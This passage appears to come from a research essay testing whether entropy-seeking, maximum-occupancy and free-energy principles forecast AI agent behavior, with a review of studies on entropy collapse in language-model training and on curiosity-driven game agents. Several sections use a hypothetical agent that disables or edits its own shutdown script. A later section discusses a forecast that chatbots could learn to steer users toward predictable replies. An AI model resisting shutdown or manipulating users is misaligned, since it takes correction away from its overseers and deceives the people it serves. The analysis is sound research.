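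Here s(x) is the entropy of the next state when the system is now at x. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's mechanical systems, the system moves to its next state by a predictable movement plus a random kick drawn from a bell curve. The predictable part shifts the curve without widening it, so s(x) depends only on how strong the kicks are. If they are equally strong everywhere, s(x) is the same number s in every state, so its average is also s and the path entropy is T × s from every starting point. The path entropy then has no slope, so there is no force, however short the steps are.

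A coin-flip walk shows the same thing. A walker on an endless line tosses a fair coin at each step and moves left or right. Each step adds 1 bit, so T steps have T bits of path entropy wherever the walker starts. Now put a wall at position 0 that forces the walker's next step to the right. That step adds nothing, so the walk loses one bit for each visit to the wall from which the walker still has to step. For a walk of four steps, the averages are:

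| Starting position | 0 (at the wall) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy in bits | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 4 |

Near the wall there is now a slope that pushes the walker away. Beyond position 4, the walker can't reach the wall in time to lose anything, so the force is zero again.

Kappen argues that the walls do not explain the behavior of the particle in the box, because the simulated collisions were elastic. A bouncing path is then the mirror image of one that never met a wall, so two different kicks still lead to two different combinations of position and velocity, whereas the wall in the coin-flip walk merges two outcomes into one. Absorbing walls would produce a force, but the behavior would then be entirely due to the walls. Kappen also allows that the derivation fails if some of the moving parts are hidden, because the next visible state then no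 longer depends only on the current visible one. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole.

Wissner-Gross and Freer had said that their force vanishes in three cases: when the dynamics are the same everywhere, when the horizon shrinks to zero, and when nothing is random. Kappen's case is much broader and includes their simplest examples. The simulated cart did swing up its pole, but if Kappen is right, the published formula doesn't explain why. *Entropically Driven Agents* nonetheless restated that formula in 2025 as the basis for modeling populations of simulated agents.

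### What the repair changes

Kappen also found a problem in continuous time, where the path entropy diverges as the steps get shorter. The usual remedy is relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system:

K(x₀) = average over paths of log [q(path) / q₀(path)]

Here q is the probability of a path under the actual dynamics, and q₀ is its probability under the reference dynamics. If both systems have the same noise and differ only by an extra push u, then in one dimension K is half the average of u² divided by the noise variance, summed over time. K can differ between starting points, so a force is possible again. But K now measures how hard something steers the system away from its reference behavior, and K is smallest when nothing steers it.

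The answer also depends on the reference, which Wissner-Gross and Freer never specified. In the coin-flip walk, if the reference walk has no wall, each forced step adds 1 bit to K, so keeping K low means staying away from the wall. But K is zero everywhere if the reference walk has the same wall, and then there is no reason to avoid it.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) treats all available future paths as equally likely instead of weighting them by the probability of each random kick. Agents therefore choose a door that leads to four final options four times as often as a door that leads to one. Kappen's argument doesn't affect this version when some states have more paths ahead of them than others. Mann and Garnett apply it to eight agents choosing between two such doors when nobody knows which is which. Averaged over the two possible arrangements, all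 eight choose the same door 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. Mann and Garnett connect this to the way fish and other animals stay in groups. The prediction is definite, but models in which animals copy better-informed neighbors also predict cohesion. Mann and Garnett describe their principle as an assumption of maximum ignorance about where the agents will end up, so it doesn't require the agents to want open futures.

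### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, replace the physical force with an agent that chooses actions. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that the goal of behavior is to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving. The value of a state is

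V(s) = average over futures of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) is the uncertainty about the next state after it takes action a. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor. A dead agent has one option, staying dead, so its value is zero from then on. An agent that follows the principle therefore tries to stay alive, even without a reward for survival.

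Maximizing entropy in this way can make an agent very predictable. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and the agent must enter one of two rooms that it can never leave. One room offers four equally good actions at every step, or 2 bits, and the other offers two, or 1 bit. The rooms have values of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits. The best policy chooses each room with probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of γ times the room's value, so it favors the four-action room by 2⁹, or 512, to 1.

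In a simulated grid of four rooms with a little food in each, an agent that maximized path entropy wandered through all four when it had plenty of energy, but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. In a cat-and-mouse game, a mouse that maximized path entropy lured the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, going clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

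Causal entropic forcing and maximum occupancy give different results on the cart and pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart held its pole upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' cart kept swinging the pole from side to side without reaching the 36-degree tilt that ended the episode, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive kept it upright. The setups differ in other ways, but the principle of keeping many futures open doesn't determine whether an agent will balance a pole or swing it. And someone who saw only a balanced pole couldn't tell whether an entropic force or an ordinary reward for survival was keeping it upright.

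Changing the weight β can also change the prediction. In one simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because opening or closing it was just another action available to the agent. With β = 1, the pet's movements counted too, and the agent left the fence open almost all the time. Agents with a high β also tended to stay in a room where their actions had random effects. But those that looked further ahead avoided the room, because they couldn't reliably get food there.

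Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and set all external rewards to zero. The robot learned to stay up, walk and sometimes jump. This shows the principle works as a training objective for a neural network. But as with the cart, the researchers built in the objective, along with the rule that falling ends the episode.

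### Entropy and staying in existence

Kiefer objects to that rule about endings because real death is not a state of zero entropy. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter spreads into a far larger number of arrangements. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that entropy maximization produces lifelike behavior only under a constraint that keeps the agent in existence. He argues that the occupancy simulations build in this constraint as an unstated assumption by dividing the world into an agent with actions and everything else. He also notes that they use β = 0 by default, which counts only the agent's own choices.

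*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) discusses Kiefer's argument and accepts that the survival mechanism is implicit. Its model still treats death as the loss of all options. This is a consistent way to set up a simulation, but it doesn't answer the point about physics.

The same choice determines what path entropy predicts about shutdown. If only the agent's actions count, being off is worth zero, so the arithmetic agent should edit the script. If everything that happens on the computer counts, the prediction could reverse, because an agent working through a list of sums produces a monotonous future, while the people who get the computer back after the shutdown might use it in many different ways. A researcher who wants to forecast an AI agent's behavior has to decide in advance which events to count.

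### Path entropy, policy entropy and the entropy bonus

Language-model developers also track policy entropy, which is easy to confuse with path entropy. Policy entropy measures how widely the agent's probabilities are spread over its possible next choices. For a language model, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in the model's responses. A model that gives one token a probability of 99% at nearly every step has very low policy entropy.

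An entropy bonus is a term that rewards policy entropy during training. In its general form, the agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ [rₜ + αH(A | sₜ)], where rₜ is the reward at step t and α sets the size of the bonus. Without the rewards, this is the maximum occupancy objective with β = 0. Developers normally add the bonus so that the agent keeps trying alternatives while it learns. They don't need it to describe the best final behavior, because a fully observed Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices.

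Some training methods instead penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this removes the preference for having many options. If the reference policy picks all available actions equally often, the score at each step is the policy's entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The best possible score is then zero, however many actions are available. Without other rewards, the agent acts at random and doesn't try to avoid death.

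Mylonas and Moreno-Bote show that agents with similar policy entropy can differ in how varied their behavior is. They compared an occupancy agent with one based on active inference, the free energy principle's account of action, in a small grid with food in two opposite corners. At one setting, the two agents had similar policy entropy and comparable lifespans, but the occupancy agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the other agent.

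### Policy entropy while language models train

Policy entropy usually falls when developers train a language model with rewards for correct answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven openly available models from four families, using three algorithms and no penalty for moving away from the original model. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Entropy then kept falling toward zero. Without measures to preserve entropy, performance R followed the curve R = −a·e^H + b, where H is the policy entropy and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

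*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) explains why this happens. Rewarding a choice that is already likely sharpens the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one flattens it, so entropy tends to fall when the model already favors the answers that training rewards. If a model gives a right answer 90% probability and a wrong one 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and raising the right answer to 99% lowers this to 0.08 bits. If the right answer started at 10%, raising it to 50% would increase the entropy to 1 bit.

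Entropy does not have to fall, however. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. By default, GRPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved 20% up or down from its value when the answers were generated. A rare but good token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% before the limit applies. Entropy collapsed under this default, but it rose during training when they raised the upper limit to 28%. In another run, an adjustable entropy bonus held entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and ended up higher than without the bonus. The curve that Cui and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how the model is trained.

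Even rounding can affect entropy, though a general principle of intelligence should presumably not depend on the number format. Petrenko and colleagues found that storing the model's outputs in a common 16-bit format makes updates hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which pushes entropy down.

Measurements on agents that use tools are scarcer. The policy entropy of a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, though in later versions entropy exploded instead. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to do research using text and images. Because entropy should fall as an agent becomes confident in useful behavior, the method treats a sustained fall as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. A collapsed agent may still make long series of tool calls that repeat nearly the same search.

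Rising entropy can be a bad sign too. In the unstable training runs in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose sharply as reward began to collapse, across the models and datasets tested. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, the reverse of an entropy bonus, without giving it any correct answers to learn from.

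Policy entropy is related to the variety of a model's responses. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a direct proxy for the diversity of a model's reasoning, and Jin and colleagues found that models with lower entropy gave less diverse responses. The two are mathematically related because, when a model writes without outside input, the entropy of its complete response is the sum of the entropies of its next-token choices. That sum also depends on length, so 3,000 tokens at an average of 0.070 have more total entropy (210) than 1,000 tokens at 0.188 (188).

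But a model's text can vary more or less than its effects on the computer. One agent might phrase its plan in a hundred ways before running the same command. Another might write 100 tokens of which only one is uncertain, an even choice between "copy" and "delete". Its policy entropy averages just 0.01 bits per token, even though that one token determines whether a folder is copied or deleted.

A claim that agents seek states with high path entropy is also about which states they reach, and an agent can reach them by choosing the same action every time. If the arithmetic agent always disabled its shutdown script, its policy entropy at that decision would be zero, but it would still keep many later actions available. Falling policy entropy is therefore compatible with Wissner-Gross and Freer's hypothesis, which concerns the futures that random motion could produce from a state.

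It counts more heavily against any claim that reward-trained models follow the maximum occupancy principle in choosing tokens. An occupancy agent gives up variety now only to gain more later, and a model that answers a math problem gains no later variety by settling on one solution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't make that claim about language models. The original hypothesis needs the same kind of test as empowerment. Researchers would have to score each available state by its path entropy, using one fixed way of sampling future paths, rather than rely on a log of average token entropy.

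## Free-energy minimization and whether it rules anything out

The free energy principle seems to imply the opposite of the path entropy principle. Living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A human body that warms or cools by fifteen degrees, for example, soon dies. Friston describes this as keeping observations unsurprising under a model of the world. The mathematics came from machine learning. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces it to Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators, who realized that approximate Bayesian inference optimizes a quantity with the same form as Helmholtz free energy, the energy a physical system has available to do work. Friston extended the idea to perception and action in living things.

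### Variational free energy

An agent can't observe the state of the world, s, directly. It receives an observation o and holds a belief q(s), which gives a probability to each possible state. It also has a generative model, P(o, s), which gives the probability of every combination of observation and state. Its variational free energy is

F = average under q of ln [q(s) / P(o, s)] = KL[q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

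KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The first term therefore measures how far the agent's belief is from the belief it ought to have, given its model and the observation. The second term is the surprise of the observation. Since the first term is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise. Researchers in this field use natural logarithms, so the results are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

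Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or broken, and its green light comes on with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it is broken. The light comes on. The overall probability of this was 0.5, so its surprise is 0.693 nats. If the agent still believes the chances are 50/50, the misfit is 0.223 nats and the free energy is 0.916. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now believe there is an 80% chance that the machine works. Once it does, the misfit is zero and the free energy falls to 0.693.

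Calculating surprise directly would mean summing over all possible states of the world, which Kenny considers hopeless for a brain. An agent can reduce free energy without doing that sum.

Changing the belief can't take free energy below 0.693 nats here. To go lower, the agent would need a different observation or a different model. If its model had given the machine a 90% chance of working, the green light would have a surprise of 0.30 nats, and no light would have a surprise of 1.35 nats. An agent that saw no light could lower its free energy by repairing the machine or by wiring the light to stay on. *Active inference* is the theory that agents choose actions in roughly this way, by predicting what they will sense and acting to make the predictions come true.

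### Expected free energy

To plan, an agent has to compare observations it hasn't received yet. Most active-inference models do this with a second quantity, expected free energy. For a plan π and one future step, it is

G(π) = average of [−ln P(o)] − average of KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]

The agent favors plans with a low G. In the first term, P(o) is a distribution over the observations the agent "prefers", so the term is high for plans that lead to unwanted outcomes. The second term is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change when it sees the result. The formula subtracts this term, so the agent has a reason to investigate what it is unsure about.

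Suppose the arithmetic agent doesn't know whether its shutdown script is active and thinks both possibilities equally likely. It can read the script or carry on without looking. If it has no preference among the three things it might see (active, inactive or nothing), each has a surprise of 1.10 nats. Reading the script would settle the question, gaining 0.69 nats of information, so G is 0.41 for reading and 1.10 for carrying on, and the agent reads the script. But if its preferences put a probability of 0.8 on seeing nothing and 0.1 on each of the other two, the agent never looks, because G is 1.61 for reading and 0.22 for carrying on.

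Expected free energy doesn't follow automatically from variational free energy. If an agent averaged its future free energy over the observations it might receive, any error in interpreting them would count against a plan. If the agent will interpret each observation correctly, this average equals expected surprise, with no bonus for curiosity. Kiefer identifies two changes that produce the usual formula for expected free energy. That formula uses the agent's beliefs about the future state before the observation instead of after it, and the overall probability of the observation instead of its probability given the state.

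These changes may be sensible, but the free energy principle doesn't require them. Kenny notes that the principle doesn't precisely define the quantity that governs action, and he derives a different definition using only standard machine-learning methods. An agent that didn't seek information would count against one formula for G, but a defender of the principle could switch to another.

### The dark room

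If organisms avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Critics keep returning to the puzzle. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the limited appeal of dark rooms shows that perception and action have purposes besides reducing surprise.

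The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the states an agent encounters, from H[S | m], their long-term surprise under the agent's model m. A dark room has a low H[S]. But a person's model includes prior beliefs, some of them innate, that people eat, drink and move around. If that model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a week alone in the dark, the week has a surprise of 6.9 nats. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

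This answers the objection by replacing a false prediction, that animals seek out dark rooms, with the claim that animals seek out whatever their model leads them to expect. That claim yields no prediction until someone describes the model. If a man did spend a year in a dark room, a defender of the principle could conclude that his model had led him to expect it. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, defends the principle against Godfrey-Smith on the grounds that what is minimized has to be assessed in each specific case. That is correct, so the principle gives no general answer about dark rooms.

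For animals, researchers can fill in some of the model beforehand. A physiologist can measure an animal's normal blood sugar and then predict that it will look for food when its blood sugar falls. This prediction could fail, but the ordinary theory of homeostasis, which says that organisms regulate their internal conditions, makes the same prediction. Learned expectations give a more distinctive one. If they work as preferences, an animal raised in a barren enclosure should prefer barren enclosures, even when a richer one is available. But if the animal chose the richer enclosure, a defender of the free-energy principle could say that it had an innate expectation of richer surroundings.

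We have no reference table of preferred states for a trained network, as we do for human blood sugar. Kiefer observes that in computer models the preference distribution works much like a reward function, and that any plan is optimal under some choice of preferences. Predicting whether the arithmetic agent will disable its script therefore requires evidence about its preferences other than its behavior toward the script.

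### The principle and the models built on it

Friston presents the free energy principle as a method, not a hypothesis about the brain. He called it a method on StarTalk, a science podcast, and again compared it to the principle of least action, which lets physicists derive an object's motion from a function called a Lagrangian. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) points out that physicists can also work backward from any law of motion and presumably find some Lagrangian that produces it, so no observed motion could refute the principle of least action by itself. Andrews, a philosopher of science, goes further and argues that asking whether the free energy principle is true is a category mistake, because it doesn't make assertions about how things are.

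The comparison with physics supports free-energy minimization less than it seems to. Physicists accepted least action because they found short Lagrangians that worked across a huge range of experiments. A free-energy modeler who needs a new generative model for every animal and every task has no such record. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, dispute the analogy itself and note that some writers call the two principles merely similar while others call them equivalent.

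Specific models of how a brain minimizes free energy, known as process theories, can be wrong. According to predictive coding, for example, neurons pass along the difference between what higher brain areas predicted and what the senses delivered. If recordings from a brain region showed no such error signals, the theory would be false for that region. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* accepts as substantive the hypothesis that the thalamus and cortex process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference. It objects to the "grand unified theory" that also covers things like the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

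### Does the mathematics apply to most systems?

Even a principle that only redescribes behavior needs a correct derivation, and the early derivations had gaps. Friston divides a system into internal states (such as brain activity), external states (the surroundings), and sensory and active states in between. The in-between states form a *Markov blanket* if knowing them makes the internal and external states statistically independent. He then makes two moves, which Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, set out:

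1. If the system has settled into a steady state, its flow consists of a movement toward less surprising states plus a circulating movement that leaves surprise unchanged.
2. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a distribution over external states, so an observer can treat the internal state as encoding a belief about the outside.

Together, these are supposed to show that anything with a Markov blanket looks as if it performs Bayesian inference about its surroundings.

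Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers define the blanket in two ways. In some, the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other. In others, they are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. Biehl and colleagues give examples of systems that meet one condition but not the other, and a counterexample to the original theorem that connected the system's motion to free energy. One later set of assumptions avoids some of these problems, but it prevents the sensory states from directly affecting the interior and the active states from directly affecting the surroundings, which makes it hard to see why they should be called sensory and active.

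Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of the observations were correct but that "none confound the FEP". They wrote that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions, where the blanket arises because few parts of the system influence each other directly. They acknowledged that early formulations hadn't made this explicit. They also presented a less restrictive set of assumptions, under which senses can affect the interior and actions can affect the outside. This seems a fair repair, but it narrows the claim from every persisting thing to things with a particular structure.

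Aguilera and colleagues examined how common that structure is in the simplest suitable systems, in which each part responds in proportion to the others, the connections are weak, and everything is subject to random noise. They found it only when the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things lack this symmetry because, for example, an animal's eyes and muscles do different jobs.

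Aguilera and colleagues' second criticism matters more for forecasting. The free-energy equations describe the average movement of many copies of a system that share the same blanket state, ignoring how each copy got there. In the linear systems they studied, this average was mostly uninformative about what any one copy did. In one example, the system spiraled in toward a resting point while the averaged equation showed movement away from it. They compare this to saying that a population maximizes its number of offspring on average, which might be true but still reveal little about what one animal will do at a given moment.

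Defenders of the principle conceded part of this critique too. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) praises the critique's rigor and accepts that it found an ambiguity, but argues that it misinterprets the relation between surprise and free energy. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) also comments on the charge that the principle is uninformative when stated in terms of probabilities of states. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) gives a more recent formulation that covers trajectories as well as states and presents the principle as an approach to mathematical modeling.

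In a philosophical objection, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying statistical models. Finding a blanket in a model of a cell doesn't by itself show that the cell has a boundary through which it senses and acts. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) responds to this kind of charge, that users of the free-energy principle mistake features of a model for features of the thing it models. In a later essay, *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that holds exactly at the right scale. An astronomer can treat the moon as a plain sphere with a position and a velocity, but someone landing on it needs to know where the craters are. Predicting what one agent will do with one script also requires that finer detail.

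The arithmetic agent also probably doesn't meet the starting assumption. The derivation by Friston, Da Costa and Parr concerns systems that have settled into a steady state, and an agent that works through a list of problems and then stops doesn't settle into one.

### A forecast about neurons in a dish

The best evidence that the free-energy principle can support a forecast comes from living neurons. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data by construction. They therefore fitted a model to the early part of an experiment and used it to predict the rest.

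They first needed a link between neurons and beliefs. They used a standard simplified network, in which a neuron's activity x changes as

dx/dt ∝ −ln[x / (1 − x)] + Wo + h

where o is the input, W contains the connection strengths and h sets the firing threshold. Activity stops changing when ln[x / (1 − x)] equals Wo + h. Bayes' rule has the same form, because the logarithm of the odds after an observation is the sum of a term for the evidence and a term for the prior belief. In the green-light example, the evidence favors "working" by 4 to 1 and the prior is even, so the sum is ln 4, or 1.39. A neuron with a total input of 1.39 settles at an activity of 0.8, which is the correct belief.

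Earlier work by the same group extended this match to learning. The group integrated the activity equation to get a cost function and showed that, for this class of networks, it is a variational free energy. Activity corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, connection strengths to beliefs about how those states produce inputs, and thresholds to prior beliefs. This correspondence alone only redescribes the network, because, by a theorem the paper cites, any system that minimizes a cost under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. But the cost function also implies a rule for how connections should change, and that rule can be wrong.

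The researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of them. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Telling the sources apart resembles separating two voices at a party. Across 100 sessions, each with 256 patterns delivered one per second, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning weakened this effect.

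The researchers used only the responses from sessions 1 to 10 to predict how the connections and responses would develop in sessions 11 to 100. In 30 experiments, the error for connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they predicted more than 80% of the responses in the final session. They also used drugs to make the cells more or less excitable, which in the model corresponds to expecting the sources to be on 80% or 20% of the time instead of 50%. Both changes disrupted learning, as they did in simulations. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet of this kind of inference in cultured neurons.

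The forecast could have failed, which sets this study apart from most work on the principle. But three details make the result less impressive than it looks. The 4% figure is the squared error divided by the squared size of the connection strengths, so the typical deviation could be up to about 20%. The researchers inferred the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of network to the recordings. Every session also repeated the same sequence of stimuli, so the later sessions tested further learning rather than responses to new patterns.

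The successful predictions came from a specific learning rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together and keeps overall activity in balance. A neuroscientist could have proposed the same rule and made the same predictions without mentioning free energy, so it is unclear how much their success supports the free-energy principle. Isomura and colleagues answer that simpler rules of this kind correspond to biased prior beliefs and can't separate the sources, so the principle helps to find the right balance. That is a reasonable case for using free energy as a guide to building models. However, the experiment doesn't test active inference, because the neurons' activity didn't affect the stimulation they received.

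### Next-token training and surprise

Language models have the clearest connection to surprise of any AI system. In pretraining, the quantity that developers minimize is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

which is the average surprise of the training text under the model. If a model raises its probability for the correct next token from 0.25 to 0.5, the surprise of that token falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats. The formula has no separate belief about hidden states, so there is no misfit term, and the loss is surprise itself.

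Developers designed pretraining to lower surprise, so the fact that it does can't confirm the principle. It also doesn't show that the trained model will act to lower surprise. The network's outputs can't change the training text, so it can lower the loss only by predicting better. Kenny compares how organisms predict their sensations with how language models predict text, but notes a difference. An organism's predictions must also meet the requirement that its future sensations stay within the range typical of a living body, whereas a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, which include many stories in which a machine shuts down as scheduled.

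Active inference is also hard to test on a model's own words. In active inference, agents act to fulfill their predictions, but a language model produces text by sampling from its predictions. Every language model therefore writes what it expects to come next, whether it edits the shutdown script or leaves it alone. Policy entropy during reinforcement learning is no better as a test. When it falls, the model's own words become less surprising to it on average, but training that rewards correct answers can also cause this.

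For an agent with tools, there is something left to forecast, because it doesn't write the computer's replies. If such agents tend to avoid surprise, then among commands that serve the task equally well, they should favor those whose output they can predict. An agent that minimized expected free energy might do the opposite and open an unfamiliar file for the information. Anyone who wants to test the idea has to choose between these formulas, and fix the preferences, before looking at what the agent does. (Game-playing agents that researchers explicitly trained to avoid surprise are a separate case, because the objective was built in.)

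### Language models as atypical active-inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, make the fullest case that the theory does predict something about language models. They argue that a language model already acts on the world but lacks a fast way to perceive the results. People carry out plans it suggests, other software runs on its output, and its text ends up on web pages. But developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what a deployed model did came back as training data. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe language models as active-inference agents with a gap between action and perception.

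They expected three developments to close this gap, each more tightly than the last. A model's published text could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune models on their conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from each exchange. As a result, they expected models to become more aware of themselves and to learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more agent-like.

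On self-awareness, they ask the reader to imagine trying to find oneself in dozens of security-camera feeds. Knowing one's hair color would help, but waving and looking for the person who waves would work far better. Models that see the consequences of their outputs should likewise find it easier to work out what and where they are. This is plausible, but it requires only the assumption that feedback is informative, which most theories of learning share.

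Kulveit and colleagues also offer an explanation of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact. Pretraining is like overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, places and speakers. A listener who hears someone draw a sword and denounce heretics can't tell whether it is history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and has to keep all three possibilities in mind. They infer that presenting training documents in a more orderly context should reduce hallucination, a prediction that experiments could disprove.

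The most important forecast is that models will learn to change the world, but it depends on a bridge assumption that ordinary training doesn't satisfy. Suppose a chatbot steers its users toward stock phrases, and developers train the next version on those conversations. The new version will have a lower loss because the text is easier to predict. But next-token training uses the conversations as fixed data. It adjusts the weights to predict the phrases better, and doesn't reward the earlier outputs for leading people to use them. A drive to make users predictable would need a process that does reward this, such as developers repeatedly keeping whichever version had the lowest loss on its own conversations.

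Since 2023, developers have built language-model agents that act and read the results within a single task. Companies deliberately made models more agent-like by rewarding them for completing tasks, which explains the change without any drive to reduce prediction error. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that companies would do this for commercial reasons. The change therefore doesn't clearly confirm their forecast that models would become more agent-like as a loop closed between their actions and their inputs, a loop they already saw in minimal form in web search and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

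A developer could test the two explanations by repeatedly training a chatbot on its own conversations, using only next-token prediction, with no rewards and no selection among versions. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the chatbot should gradually come to steer users toward replies it can predict. If training only improves prediction, the chatbot should get better at predicting users' replies without influencing them any more than before. The test would need a control group, because a model trained on its own output may become repetitive, and users may give more predictable replies to a repetitive chatbot even if it has no tendency to steer them.

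## Tests of these objectives on deep reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can run two kinds of experiment on these principles in video games and simulated robots. They can train an agent on surprise, entropy or empowerment alone and see what it learns to do. They can also train an agent on something else, such as a game's score, and then calculate these quantities for it. Only the second kind can test a prediction about agents trained for other rewards, because the first builds the objective in, as Wissner-Gross and Freer did with their cart.

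### Curiosity without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 games and simulations without showing them the score. The agents' only reward was surprise. At each step, a network predicted the result of the agent's action, and the agent earned the size of the error:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current image, aₜ is the action, φ converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the prediction of that list for the next image. The network kept learning, so familiar events gave less and less reward and the agent had to find new ones. This kind of curiosity is the opposite of avoiding surprise and is closely related to keeping experience varied, though it isn't one of the four proposals.

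The agents also received no signal when a game ended, because such a signal can reveal information about the score. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will score well. The curious agents still avoided dying without this signal, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

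Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the 48 Atari games with the better of the two main choices for φ, and in 70% with the other, an untrained random network. But random play is an easy standard to beat, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse. Agents that predicted raw pixels did poorly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

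In Pong, the curious agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score leveled off, so it had learned to keep the ball moving rather than to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software broke down and started cycling through background colors.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in so many games because designers lead players onward by showing them new things. This seems right, so success in games is weak evidence that curiosity would work in environments nobody designed to be interesting.

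### The noisy TV

A well-known weakness of curiosity is that random events never stop being surprising. Suppose a TV shows one of 32 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model can't predict the next channel, so each press has a surprise of 5 bits, however often the agent has pressed before. A corridor stops being surprising after a few visits, so an agent rewarded for surprise should stay with the TV. An empowerment-seeking agent would gain almost nothing from the TV, as with the randomly blinking lamp.

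Burda and colleagues created this situation in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the last room. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the room. With curiosity added, agents usually learned to reach it every time. Putting a TV with a button in the maze slowed learning drastically, although some agents still solved the maze after long training.

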